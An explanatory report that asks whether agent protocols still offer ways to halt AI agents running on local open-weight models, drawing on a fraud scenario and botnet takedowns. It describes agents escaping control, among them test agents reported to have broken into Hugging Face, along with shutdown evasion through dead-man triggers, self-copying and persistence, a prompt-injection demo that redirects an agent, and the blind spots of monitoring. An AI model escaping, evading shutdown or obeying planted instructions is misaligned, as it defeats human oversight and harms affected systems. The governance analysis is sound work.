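# Does Agent Protocol Design Still Matter for Stopping AI Agents That Run on Local Open-Weight Models?

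## The claim and what it assumes

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model plans and takes actions over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. Agents write software, book travel and manage files for their owners. A faulty or malicious agent can also delete data, spend money or break into a computer, so lawmakers, companies and researchers have started to ask how to stop one that is already running. *Haltability* is the ability of some party to stop a running agent, or a population of agents, soon enough to limit harm. A *halting point* is a service or organisation whose refusal or shutdown would stop an agent or its harmful activity.

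The company that hosts an agent's model is the most familiar halting point. *Agent protocols*, the shared rules by which agents find, identify, message, pay or delegate to each other, may supply more. For example, a directory can drop an agent, or a payment service can refuse it. One argument holds that the design of these protocols stops mattering once agents run on downloaded models on their owners' hardware, because no outside provider can then switch them off.

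### The parts of a running agent

Every agent contains a trained model, which consists of *weights*, the numbers fixed by training. Whoever has the weights can run the model. Running it to produce output is called *inference*, which for large models takes specialised processors. On its own, a model can only produce output. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, gives the example of an email. When a user tells a model to send one, the model outputs a request, and the email is sent only if the program that holds the email account carries out that request.

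That program is the *harness*, the software that gives the model memory and tools and runs it in a loop. The harness sends the model a goal, a list of available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns text that names the next step, such as opening a web page. The harness performs the step, adds the result to the record and sends everything back, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or something interrupts it. The harness also includes the storage that carries memories between sessions and the agent's connections to outside systems, according to *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control. Many of those connections need credentials, the passwords and digital keys that open an account.

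Software engineers describe an AI agent with the formula "Agent = Model + Harness", which Hu and Rong (2026) adopt in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*. They think the harness shapes an agent's behavior more than the model does. One set of weights can drive thousands of quite different agents, and a programmer can rework an open-source harness in hours. The harness is also easier to stop than the model because it is conventional software. Perez points out that revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection works on the harness whatever the model produces.

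### Hosted, hybrid and local agents

The model and the harness can run in different places, and where each runs determines who can cut the agent off from its model.

| Arrangement | Model runs on | Harness runs on | Who can withdraw the model | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | a provider's machines | a provider's machines | the provider | an agent inside ChatGPT |
| Hybrid | a provider's machines | the user's machine | the provider | Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent |
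| Local | the operator's hardware | the operator's hardware | the operator | OpenClaw with a downloaded model |

A hybrid agent is easy to mistake for a local one because it runs on the owner's computer, reads the owner's files and stores its memory there. However, it uses a model on the provider's servers for every reasoning step. OpenClaw, an open-source harness that spread quickly in early 2026, can run with either a local or a remote model, so an observer can't identify the kind of agent from the software's name.

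A local agent needs an *open-weight model*, one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *Frontier models*, the most capable at a given date, mostly stay on their makers' servers. Two techniques help a downloaded model run on modest equipment. *Quantization* stores each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory but lowers quality somewhat. A *mixture-of-experts model* uses only a fraction of its weights for each piece of text it produces, which reduces the computation. Hu and Rong mention a Mac Mini, a small desktop computer, running a quantized model with 27 billion weights.

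Bollinger and colleagues note that an agent running on a local open-weight model leaves no billing relationship and no third party who can see what it is doing. People also can't count on the refusals that developers train into their models. The same study cites an analysis of 8,608 repositories of safety-modified models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which found that the modified versions complied with 80% of unsafe prompts, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified models.

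Many people who run their own models do so on rented servers, where the provider can still close their account. Hu and Rong place such cloud services near one end of a scale. An organisation's own machines and small home devices are further along, and the far end is open markets where software matches anyone selling processor time with anyone buying it. An agent that buys its computing on one of those markets is not strictly local, though it may be just as hard to reach.

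### What agent protocols do

Early agents ran inside a single application, whose owner already knew and trusted every component. According to the *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (2026), a proposal for open agent networks, one organisation's agent now has to find, identify and rely on agents and tools that belong to another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how an agent calls tools and exchanges context with the servers that offer them. The Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents hand tasks to one another and advertise their abilities on "Agent Cards" (Wang, You and colleagues, *Agentic Peer-to-Peer Networks*, 2026).

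A *peer-to-peer protocol* is an agent protocol that works without a central server or registry. *NostrAgent* (2026) describes one in which an owner creates an agent's identity as a pair of cryptographic keys, without using an outside service, and can move it between message relays without registering again. The power to revoke the identity belongs to the agent's operator, whereas a protocol built around a registry could give a similar power to whoever runs the registry.

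Agents can also act without an agent protocol. Some control an ordinary web browser, clicking and typing as a person would. Bollinger and colleagues report an interviewee's view that such an agent, when run locally, leaves the same traces as a human using the same machine.

### Three meanings of halting

People who discuss "kill switches" often mean different things by "stopping" an agent, and a measure that stops an agent in one sense can fail to stop it in another.

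Stopping one agent means ending a particular running program. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a commercial product for this, MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch. It lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. But it can be unclear what counts as one agent. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) describes a design in which an agent's identity, memory and code survive a change of model, harness or server, so switching off a server may only pause the agent until somebody starts it again elsewhere. An agent's work can also continue after the agent stops. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a separate program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, so shutting down the agent triggers the task.

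Stopping a population means ending many agents, perhaps copies of one another, run by many people. When they all depend on one hosted model, a single decision can stop them. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. According to Perez, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Any agent that ran on them had to switch models or stop. To stop local agents, somebody would have to reach the owners or their machines one by one. How hard that is depends on how many owners there are. Moltbook, a social network for agents, claimed to have 1.5 million agents in early 2026, but Fortune (2026) reported that an investigation by the security firm Wiz found roughly 17,000 people controlling them, an average of 88 agents each.

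The remaining possibility is to end a harmful activity while the agents keep running. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from or controlling the machines that held the agents' weights. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

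None of this reverses what an agent has already done, such as sending messages, making payments or changing other people's records. This is why the definition of haltability includes the words "soon enough".

### The argument in four steps

With these terms in place, the case against protocol design runs as follows:

1. Halts built into a protocol bind only the agents that depend on that protocol.
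2. A local agent has no upstream provider who could switch it off.
3. Local agents are, or soon will be, capable enough for the harms that matter.
4. So protocol design hardly affects haltability.

The argument seems to have no single author. The closest published version is Smith's *The AI Kill Switch is Dead*, an essay prompted by OpenClaw's sudden popularity. Smith wrote that a central switch still existed because OpenClaw relied on hosted models such as Claude, but that it would vanish once people connected powerful open models instead. He warned that if 100,000 copies of a rogue system were on local machines, there would be no chief executive to call and no server to shut down. The essay covers premises 2 and 3 but does not discuss protocols. As a remedy, Smith proposes a government response team equipped with AI systems that hunt rogue agents.

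Two other works accept much of this picture but conclude that protocols still matter. In the newsletter Hyperdimensional, the writer considers the arrival of "self-sovereign" agents inevitable. These agents would pay for their own computing, and their weights would not sit in any single place where a human could shut them down. He or she argues that society will therefore need persistent identifiers for agents, and protocols to support them, so that businesses can refuse criminal agents and somebody can freeze their assets. Hu and Rong likewise argue that protocol still works where law, social norms and markets no longer do. The full argument is therefore a reconstruction, since its premises have defenders but the writers closest to the subject reject its conclusion about protocols.

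Premise 1 is nearly true by definition. Hu and Rong concede that even the protocols they favour govern only agents that enter them. The premise's importance depends on how many agents rely on a given protocol and what an agent loses by leaving it. Technical specifications can show what a protocol can refuse. The best evidence of what people do after a refusal is probably the record of earlier peer-to-peer software, whose users often faced the same choice between accepting a block and moving elsewhere.

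Premise 2 is also sound for the model itself, as American bills illustrate. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu. California's vetoed S.B. 1047 would have extended a shutdown duty to modified versions of a model, but only those under the developer's control. A developer has no control over a model file on someone else's disk. Some people want local models for that reason. Blockchain Commons, which promotes self-hosted computing, took the June withdrawal as proof that a government can switch off a hosted frontier model for everyone overnight.

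An agent without a provider may still have points where someone can halt it. Perez lists six sites where someone can interrupt an agent: the model, the interfaces to tools and services, the server that runs the harness, the servers that run the model, the processors beneath them, and the power supply. The operator of a local agent controls the model, the servers and the processors, but the electricity usually comes from a utility, and many of the tools and services belong to other people. Testing premise 2 therefore means finding out what local agents connect to in practice, and whether anyone who runs those systems can refuse them in time.

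The argument depends most on premise 3, which is also the premise most likely to change from month to month. A software engineer whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed called local models on machines costing under $5,000 "really not that smart". WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, published in 2026, describes open-weight models as not far behind proprietary ones. Both can be right if the best open-weight models need far more than a home computer. Three kinds of evidence are relevant: benchmark measurements of the *capability lag*, the time between a closed model reaching a capability level and an open-weight model matching it; the memory and money that a capable local agent requires; and controlled tests of what weaker models can already do. The phrase "harms that matter" also needs a precise definition, since a model good enough to run a fraud may be useless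 for finding unknown flaws in well-defended software.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion also assumes that local agents can do their harm without the protocol. Where an agent runs doesn't determine whether it needs one, since a local agent might rely on a protocol to find partners or get paid, and a hosted agent might use none. Hyperdimensional and Hu and Rong roughly share the view that losing the provider as a halting point could even make the remaining ones more valuable. A protocol seems to offer little help in stopping a single program on its owner's machine, but it may help much more against an activity that needs other agents, outside services or payments. Records of real incidents can show who, if anyone, stopped such activities.

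## What a protocol can and cannot stop: the conceptual arguments

Agent protocols can handle discovery, identity, messaging, delegation and payment, but few handle all five. *NostrAgent* points out that MCP and A2A, the two dominant protocols, leave open who an agent is, what authority it has and how it pays. Their users need other systems for those jobs. Each job offers a different way to stop an agent, and a local agent can use the ordinary web instead for some jobs much more easily than for others.

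### Five functions and their halts

Most exchanges begin with discovery, when one agent finds another. In A2A, an agent that needs help downloads another agent's Agent Card, which lists its skills and the address where it takes requests. A directory of these cards is a halting point because whoever runs it can remove a misbehaving agent. New partners then can't find the agent there, but anyone who already has its address can still reach it. Its owner can also post the card on a website or list it in another directory. Some designers deliberately remove this halting point. In NostrAgent, agents publish their descriptions on several relays, which are servers that store and forward messages, so that no single relay can suppress them.

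The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) uses a longer chain of lookups. According to *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026), a caller can start from a readable name, which leads to a "decentralised identifier", then to a document with the agent's keys and addresses, and then to a description of what the agent offers. The chain is less decentralised than that term suggests. Emilov (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Communication Protocols*, a Delft University of Technology thesis, notes that ANP fetches its identity documents from ordinary web servers, and that A2A relies on the authorities that issue the web's security certificates. A web host or domain registrar could therefore cut off many of these agents without knowing anything about agent protocols.

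Identity could support a stronger halt. If an issuer cancels an agent's credentials, everyone who checks them will turn the agent away. Current protocols barely support this. A2A bases trust on the Agent Card, but the agent's side writes the card and does not have to sign it, according to *A2ABreak* (2026). *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) compares four protocols and finds that MCP does not enforce the cancellation of access tokens, and that ANP credentials can remain valid after an update that should have replaced them. A local agent without such an identity can still open an email account or use websites as a person would. The email provider can close the account, but a new one is easy to open.

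Messaging is the easiest function to replace. A2A agents contact each other directly over the web, so there is often no intermediary that could drop their messages. Where relays carry the messages, a sender blocked by one relay can switch to another, or to email or a chat app. Agents can also change channels in the middle of a job. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes a demonstration in which researchers at the security firm Zenity Labs used planted instructions to make an OpenClaw agent set up a new chat connection. The agent then took messages from the researchers' bot on Telegram.

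With delegation, one agent gives another a limited part of its authority. In NostrAgent's running example, a forecasting agent lets a helper make read-only weather queries for 24 hours. Each further handover can only narrow the permission. If the operator cancels the original permission, all those derived from it become invalid too, which can stop a whole tree of helpers at every service that checks their permissions. The time limit does the same even if nobody notices a problem. But only the operator can cancel the permission, so this protects owners from their own runaway agents and does not protect the public from a dishonest owner, whose agents can also share one password and skip delegation altogether.

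Payment is probably the hardest to do without. Mastercard's Agent Pay started in Australia in January 2026, and Reid and colleagues report that the merchant and the banks on both sides can each recognise that an agent made the purchase. Any of them could presumably refuse it. Cryptocurrency offers a way around them. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that whoever has the key to a cryptographic wallet controls the money, and that nobody can disable the wallet at the protocol level. However, most companies and customers keep their money in banks, and an agent that avoids the agent-payment schemes by using its owner's bank account comes under the same fraud controls as a human criminal.

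### A thousand agents running an invoice fraud

Suppose a gang runs 1,000 agents. Each one picks a company, finds out who its suppliers are and sends it an invoice that looks like a real supplier's but contains the gang's bank details. If the accounts department has a question, the agent answers it. Some companies take invoices by email, and others have their own agents that receive invoices through a protocol.

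Where the gang's model runs and how the protocol works determine who can stop the fraud. In the table, a protocol with halting points has a registry that issues and can cancel identities, and payment services that check the registry before moving money. A protocol without halting points lets agents generate their own identities and uses interchangeable relays and cryptocurrency.

| | Protocol with halting points | Protocol without halting points |
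|---|---|---|
| **Hosted model** | The model provider can stop all 1,000 agents. The registry can cancel their identities, and payment services can refuse transfers. | The model provider can stop all 1,000 agents. Banks, email providers and the targeted companies can block individual attempts. |
| **Local model** | Nobody upstream can stop the agents. The registry can cancel their identities, and payment services can refuse transfers. | Nobody can stop the whole population remotely. Banks, email providers and the targeted companies can block individual attempts. |

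With a hosted model and a registry, several parties could stop the gang. If the model provider recognises the 1,000 agents as one operation, it can close the accounts behind them, which cuts every agent off from the model it needs to reason. If the provider misses the fraud, the registry or a payment service may still catch it.

Without the registry, the provider is the only organisation that can stop all the agents at once. The gang can respond by opening new accounts, moving to another provider or downloading an open-weight model. Downloading a model moves the gang permanently to the bottom row of the table. A provider's power over criminals therefore shrinks as open-weight models get better, even if most criminals still prefer hosted ones.

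In the third case, the agents run on a local model and the protocol has halting points. Only the gang can switch off the agents, unless the police find the machines. The registry can still cancel the agents' identities. Companies that check identities then reject the invoices, and the payment services refuse to pay them. The agents keep running and writing invoices, but they can no longer deliver them through the protocol and have to use email.

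When the gang has a local model and the protocol has no halting points, companies defend themselves with the measures they already use against human fraudsters. Banks freeze the accounts that receive the money, email providers block senders, and careful accountants phone the real supplier before they accept new bank details. These measures can work well, but each stops a single payment or account, and some companies will pay before anyone warns them.

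A registry that cancels identities one at a time is in a race. Qu and colleagues state the condition for such races in their study of agents that earn money and copy themselves to rented servers. The population persists when the rate at which new copies start exceeds the rate at which defenders remove them:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

The same arithmetic applies to identities. If the registry cancels 200 a day and the gang registers 50 new ones, the number of identities falls by 150 a day and reaches zero within a week. If the gang can register 300 a day, the number grows by 100 a day. The difficulty of registering a new identity therefore matters as much as the speed of cancellation. Reid and colleagues suggest that identity systems bind each agent to a verified person, which would let the registry cancel all 1,000 identities with one decision. The binding also makes it harder for one party to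 pose as many, which security researchers call a *Sybil attack*.

### Do protocol halts matter more once the model host is gone?

The table suggests that the registry is more important in the bottom row, where no model provider stands behind it. A little probability shows when this is true. Let *h* be the chance that the model provider stops the fraud in time, and *r* the chance that the registry and payment services do. If the two act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

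1 − (1 − h)(1 − r)

With a hosted model, the protocol's halting points therefore add r(1 − h) to the chance of success. With a local model they add the full r, which is larger whenever h is above zero. Take invented values of 60% for the provider and 50% for the protocol. With a hosted model, the protocol raises the chance of stopping the fraud from 60% to 80%, a gain of 20 percentage points. With a local model it raises the chance from zero to 50%. Protocol halts do matter more in the second case, though the public is worse off, because the fraud now succeeds half the time instead of a fifth of the time. (The calculation leaves out banks and other defences that exist in every cell.)

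The result assumes that the registry would do equally well without the provider. In practice, the registry might learn about the fraud from the provider, which sees the agents' work. If the registry's chance of success without such tips is only 15%, its halts add 15 points when the model is local, less than the 20 they add when it is hosted. The result also assumes that the fraud passes through the protocol. If the gang sends all its invoices by email, r is zero wherever the model runs.

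When agents run on local models, no model host can stop them. Being able to halt them through the protocol is then more valuable, but only if someone other than a host can detect the activity and the agents can't easily bypass the protocol. Critics and defenders of protocol design disagree mostly about these two conditions, although few of them put it that way.

### The case that protocols are secondary

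The model provider's clearest advantage is in detection. Bollinger and colleagues distinguish four ways to deploy an agent and ask what outsiders could see of each. Two of these, an agent that an organisation runs in its own cloud environment and one that a software vendor has built into a product, correspond roughly to hosted agents. Outsiders see almost nothing of them unless data leaks, but the provider or vendor has detailed records. Network monitoring can in principle detect a hybrid agent's requests to its model provider. For a fully local agent, the traces visible from outside are "close to zero".

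Bollinger and colleagues conclude from their interviews that traffic to inference providers is the most reliable place to detect agents that have escaped control. They reason that any agent that needs a frontier model has to send its requests through one of a few large providers. In the invoice fraud, a provider might notice hundreds of similar requests for fake invoices, while each company sees only the invoice it receives.

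The same study documents limits to this advantage. So many legitimate programs contact model providers that the volume of traffic alone reveals little, and some providers let business customers turn off logging of their inputs and outputs. An outsider who spots suspicious traffic still has to persuade the provider to act. The argument also assumes that capable models will stay in large data centres, which interviewees inferred from the price of hardware. Once a local model is good enough to cause a particular harm, the best detection point no longer covers it.

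The remaining evidence about local agents is mostly reports from the people they deal with. Bollinger and colleagues cite earlier work by Chan and others, which says that such a report may be the only outside record that anything happened. A registry could collect these reports and cancel identities based on them. It would act later than a vigilant provider would, after at least one company had noticed an attempt. Neither governments nor companies have committed to investigating the reports that existing incident databases receive.

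Some interviewees cast doubt on agent-specific measures in general. One engineer advised defenders to treat agents like human attackers, since the two leave similar traces. Another expert said that the teams who defend company networks don't record whether an attack involves AI, because that doesn't affect their immediate job of stopping the attack. If they are right, ordinary security and banking controls may stop most of the invoice fraud without any agent protocol, and protocol halts would be secondary even in the bottom row of the table.

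A second argument concerns model weights. Barnett (2026) examines in *The Closing Window* whether governments could still restrain advanced AI if they decided they had to. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, the specialised processors that AI developers use, and most of these are in large data centres that governments can find. Running the finished model may take only a few. The weights of the largest open models occupy about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and nobody has found a way to prove to others that every copy is gone. Barnett concludes that if a developer publishes a model small enough to run on an unmonitored cluster, preventing people from running it could become effectively impossible.

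He therefore wants governments to act before such a model exists, by tracking chips, preparing limits on training and steering small buyers towards remote computing services instead of their own chips. Protocols have no role in this plan. Barnett sees few options once a dangerous model that can spread by itself has been released. He cites a RAND report that explored disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the global internet, and he doubts that even these measures would be enough.

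Barnett makes a good case that nobody can reliably stop a released model from running. That supports the second premise of the argument against protocol design, that a local agent has no upstream provider who could switch it off. It doesn't establish the conclusion, because a fraud can fail even if the model behind it keeps running. But Barnett is writing about models that could cause a catastrophe or help build others that could, and for some of those harms, no protocol could interrupt the agent's work. An agent that helps its owner plan a biological weapon can finish its part on one machine, without contacting another agent or receiving a payment. At most, a supplier could later refuse to sell the owner the materials.

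### The case for identities that others check

The case for protocols depends on other people being able to refuse to deal with an agent. Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, compares his proposed identifiers to American Social Security numbers, which stay the same for life. He argues that everyone who deals with a person's agent should be able to see that it belongs to that person, so that the owner answers for what it does. An agent without an owner would have its own identifier, so that businesses could exclude it if it committed crimes and still trade with law-abiding agents.

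Ball's proposal works through incentives as well as force. He opposes a ban on all ownerless agents because lawful ones would then have no reason to stay in the legitimate economy and might turn to crime. An agent whose identity gives it access to customers and payments has something to lose. He also thinks nobody should be able to rent large amounts of cloud computing anonymously. In his view, the cost of computation is the only built-in limit on how far agents can spread, so identity checks on renters would help enforce it. These checks would hardly affect a gang that already has its hardware and pays only for electricity.

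One variant would tie the identifier to the agent's model or model family, so that serious crimes by some copies could lead businesses to exclude all ownerless copies. Ball presents this partly as a thought experiment. The variant suits open-weight models poorly because their users can modify the weights or lie about which model they run, and a blacklist covering a popular model would exclude many agents that had done nothing wrong.

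Reid and colleagues reach a similar position from the side of organisations that use agents. They describe three levels of governance: one organisation controls all the agents in a system, several organisations agree on common rules, or agents meet strangers in an open environment where no party has the authority to issue identities to everyone or enforce a shutdown. If agents in the open environment learn to copy themselves, obtain computing power and evade shutdown, they could outlast the task they were made for. An organisation can limit the spending and number of copies of its own agents, but not of anyone else's.

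An organisation can, however, choose whom its agents deal with. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations configure their agents to interact only through infrastructure they trust and to refuse other contacts. A company that applied this rule to invoices would protect itself from the fraud in the example without waiting for a law or a global registry. It would still have to be wary of its counterparties, since a checked identity shows who is responsible for an agent but not whether the agent is honest.

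Much of the necessary infrastructure doesn't exist. According to Reid and colleagues, the technical standards for decentralised identifiers are mature, but agents lack a widely trusted issuer. They compare this to web encryption before Let's Encrypt, a free, automatic certificate service that helped make encryption nearly universal. Commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but self-hosted agents, which no provider can switch off, have no comparable issuer.

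Credentials are also hard to cancel. Without a central service that stays in contact with everyone who might check a credential, nobody can reliably announce that it is no longer valid. Designers get around this by making credentials expire quickly, which suits short tasks better than agents that run for months. If a problem has spread across several marketplaces and registries, their operators would have to act together to stop it. Reid and colleagues find that these operators have no forum for doing so and no clear legal protection if they interrupt honest business. Ball agrees that the identity system he wants is nowhere near ready. The argument for protocols is therefore mostly about systems that people could build but have not, and existing systems such as Agent Pay cover a small part of what it proposes.

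Designers can also leave out halt mechanisms, which may be hard to add later. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), which proposes a blockchain-based agent, treats a vote-to-pause mechanism as a prerequisite for letting such agents earn money and reproduce.

### Ignoring or forking the protocol

One objection is that a criminal will not use a protocol that can stop him. His agents could ignore it and use the ordinary web, or they could *fork* it, which means copying its rules and software without the parts that allow a halt.

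Agents that ignore the protocol are a serious problem for identity checks. Reid and colleagues point out that an agent can use an organisation's entrance for people even if there is a separate one for agents, and that the puzzles websites use to tell the two apart are becoming less effective. A company that checks every agent but pays any plausible invoice that arrives by email has gained little. To close this gap, it would also have to verify the people who send it invoices. Ball accepts that human users will need unique identifiers too, although he wants to preserve anonymous speech.

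The effect of a halt thus depends on how many potential victims require the check. Suppose 30% of companies accept invoices only from senders with a valid identity. A gang without one loses 300 of every 1,000 targets and can still write to the other 700. If 95% of companies require a valid identity, with the same protocol code, the gang has 50 targets left and the fraud may no longer cover its costs.

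Forking a protocol now takes little technical work. Emilov's DelftClaw system lets agents exchange a protocol as a written description, which each agent's language model turns into working code. In tests with three models and four protocols, the independently written versions reproduced the specified behaviour of a human-written version. Agents could therefore adopt a new protocol after a single message, without a registry or a human programmer. A gang could use the same method to remove a registry's controls.

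But a fork copies a protocol's rules, not its members. The gang's 1,000 agents can coordinate quite well on a private fork, since they all work for the same people and don't need to check each other. Halts in the original protocol can't stop that internal traffic. The companies the gang wants to rob aren't on the fork, though, so the agents have to return to the checked network or use email to reach them. Halting points are most useful where an agent has to deal with somebody who doesn't already cooperate with it.

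Agents that need help from strangers may lose more by forking their network than file-sharing users did. Wang and colleagues compare agent networks with file-sharing networks such as BitTorrent. Somebody who downloads a file can check it against its hash, a short code calculated from the contents, so it hardly matters who supplied it, but there is no such test for a promise to carry out a task. They suggest relying on reputation when little is at stake, on small test tasks when more is, and on signed records of the work for the riskiest jobs. A fork begins without a history of honest dealing, and a gang could fill it with invented agents that recommend each other.

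How much an agent loses by leaving also depends on design. A NostrAgent identity keeps its endorsements when it moves to another relay. That protects honest users from a relay that treats them unfairly, but it also lets an agent leave without giving up its reputation. If a registry keeps the reputations itself, an agent loses more by leaving, and the registry has more power, including the power to exclude people by mistake or under political pressure.

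A registry that abuses this power may lose its honest members too. Once enough of them move to a fork, excluded agents can find customers, partners and victims there, and exclusion from the original network is no longer much of a threat. A halting point in a protocol therefore works only while most of the people worth dealing with choose to stay.

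## The historical record: shutting down earlier peer-to-peer software

Software that no company can switch off has existed for more than twenty years. File-sharing programs ran on their users' own computers, and botnet software runs on networks of computers that criminals have infected and control from a distance. How these programs found and contacted each other mattered a great deal to halting them, so running locally does not make protocols irrelevant.

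### Napster and its successors

Napster's users copied music directly from each other's computers, but their searches went through the company's machines. Napster indexed its users' files and provided the network for the exchange, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *Why Grokster Stands Where Napster Fell* (2003). In agent protocol terms, it controlled discovery. Without the index, users still had the program and their songs but couldn't find anyone to trade with.

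The index also exposed the company to legal liability. The American record industry notified Napster of more than 12,000 infringing files, and an appeals court held that an operator who learns of such files and does not remove them contributes to the infringement. Napster shut down its network in July 2001.

Grokster, StreamCast and Kazaa offered replacements. At first all three used the same technology, FastTrack, so users of one program could trade files with users of the others. StreamCast then switched to Gnutella, an open protocol that no company owned. The Corporate Counsel Business Journal notes that neither Grokster nor StreamCast kept a central index. Grokster couldn't alter its program, because it licensed the software and had no access to the source code.

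Film studios, record companies and songwriters sued Grokster and StreamCast. In 2003 the trial judge in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios, Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.*, in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, ruled for the two companies, partly because their users could have gone on sharing files without interruption even if either company had turned off every computer it controlled. For a while, being unable to stop users was a good legal defence, which probably encouraged companies to leave out ways of stopping them.

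In 2005, the Supreme Court allowed copyright owners to sue companies that induce infringement. Grokster agreed to pay $50 million and closed its free service, but Fox News reported that nobody expected the closure to have an immediate effect on people who already had the software. The courts couldn't recall those copies, even though they could stop a company from distributing more.

Napster and Grokster both ran on private computers, and many of their users wanted the same songs. The main technical difference was who ran discovery, which determined whether closing one company would stop the sharing. This is evidence that protocol design matters even for local software. It also supports the critics of protocol halts, because users who lost a network with a halting point could easily move to one that had none.

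### Which botnets could defenders disrupt?

Early botnets, which are networks of infected machines called *bots*, took orders from a central server. Once the police or a security company seized the server, the bots received no more orders. Criminals responded with peer-to-peer botnets, in which each bot keeps a list of other bots and passes orders to them.

Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of how well peer-to-peer botnets withstood attack in *SoK: P2PWNED* (2013). They took the malicious programs apart to learn their protocols, then described each botnet as a graph, with infected machines as points and the entries in their contact lists as connections. In this model, defenders disrupt a botnet by changing its connections. The most common method is *sinkholing*, which replaces a bot's contacts with computers that the defenders control, so that the bot keeps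 running but can communicate only with those computers.

The researchers first counted the bots in eleven active botnets over 24 hours in November 2012. In the larger Sality botnet, a crawler that requested each bot's list of contacts found 22,351 internet addresses, while a sensor that joined the network and waited for bots to contact it found 912,090. Most of the machines the crawler missed were behind home routers or firewalls, where it couldn't reach them. Anyone who counts local agents from outside may miss machines for the same reason.

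The team then built prototype attacks and tried them on live botnets but did not attempt a full takedown. Its conclusions therefore rest on small tests and analysis of each program's code.

| Family | Addresses seen in 24 hours | Verdict | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelihos | about 15,000 (crawler only) | Could be disrupted | Bots readily replaced their contacts with ones a stranger supplied |
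| ZeroAccess | about 1.4 million (newer version) | Could be disrupted | Bots accepted new contacts easily and had no backup channel |
| Sality | about 1 million | Resisted | Bots held on to contacts that had proved reliable |
| Zeus | about 190,000 | Resisted | Bots cut off from their peers could reach the operators another way |

Operators of all four families also signed their commands cryptographically, so defenders couldn't order the bots to delete themselves. Storm, an older botnet, lacked this protection, and researchers showed in 2008 that anyone could have sent it commands.

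No provider could switch off the machines in any of these botnets, but defenders could disrupt some far more easily than others, largely because their protocols differed. Removing the central server still left ways to halt a botnet. Bots had to cooperate with peers whose identity they couldn't check, so a defender could pose as a peer. Rossow and colleagues found that every botnet they examined was vulnerable to at least one form of attack.

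However, a network may keep running even when there is a way to shut it down. ZeroAccess was among the longest-lived botnet families even though it was fairly easy to sinkhole. Somebody has to study each protocol, and attacking a network of millions of machines takes resources that may have to stay in place for years.

### The GameOver Zeus takedown

The peer-to-peer version of Zeus, known as GameOver Zeus, appeared in September 2011. It stole banking passwords, which its operators used to send their victims' money abroad. Rossow and colleagues had predicted that sinkholing it would work only temporarily unless defenders also closed its backup channel, which would require several domain registries to act together. In 2014 the authorities sinkholed it and closed the backup channel, with help from some of the same researchers.

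The US Department of Justice and the FBI led the operation with police from more than ten countries. Private companies, including Dell SecureWorks and CrowdStrike, supplied much of the technical work. Caldwell (2014) described the sequence of events in *Assistant Attorney General Leslie R. Caldwell Delivers Remarks*. Ukrainian authorities seized and copied key command servers in Kiev and Donetsk on May 7. Prosecutors obtained sealed charges against the alleged administrator, Evgeniy Bogachev, on May 19, and court orders to redirect the infected machines on May 28. Two days later, the FBI and its partners began seizing servers in seven countries, while the criminals fought all weekend to keep control of their network.

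According to CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014), defenders had to cut three connections at roughly the same time to shut down the Gameover Zeus botnet: the links between the bots, the backup channel and the operators' own servers. Missing any one of them could have let the criminals recover. Sandee, Werner and Peterson, who took part in the operation, explain in *Gameover Zeus* (2015) that breaking up the peer network stopped bots from passing information to each other but left a route to the operators open. Closing that route required help from internet providers. The backup channel relied on a changing list of web addresses, which domain registries had to redirect. Some registries volunteered, while others wanted a court order.

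Estimates of the botnet's size vary widely. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* put it at 500,000 to 1 million computers, about a quarter of them in the United States. CrowdStrike reported more than 2 million machines in quarantine within days. Counting methods may explain part of the gap, since a computer can change its internet address and researchers' monitoring tools sometimes posed as bots. Caldwell said the operation had freed more than 300,000 machines over the first weekend.

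A "freed" computer was no longer under the criminals' control, but it could still have the malicious program on it. In July 2014 the Department of Justice told the court that all or nearly all the active bots now communicated only with its substitute server. But CRN's *DOJ: Cryptolocker Trojan Is Now Out Of Commission* (2014) reports that the number of infected machines had fallen by just 31% in about a month, from 200,407 to 137,863. The authorities did not delete anything from people's computers. They gave lists of infected addresses to internet providers and others, who could warn the owners.

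The operation also disabled CryptoLocker, ransomware that GameOver Zeus had helped spread. CryptoLocker had to contact its operators' servers before it could encrypt a victim's files. Without access to those servers, it could still infect new computers but could no longer encrypt their files.

The criminals tried to return. Dell SecureWorks' *Gameover Zeus Re-emerges Without Peer-to-Peer Capability* describes a new version of GameOver Zeus that researchers found in spam emails on July 10. The new version had no peer-to-peer network, and the old network remained under the defenders' control. When the researchers took over one of the web addresses that the new version used, 177 infected machines contacted it in twelve hours. That is only a partial count, but the operators were clearly restarting from a much smaller base.

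### What stays behind after a takedown

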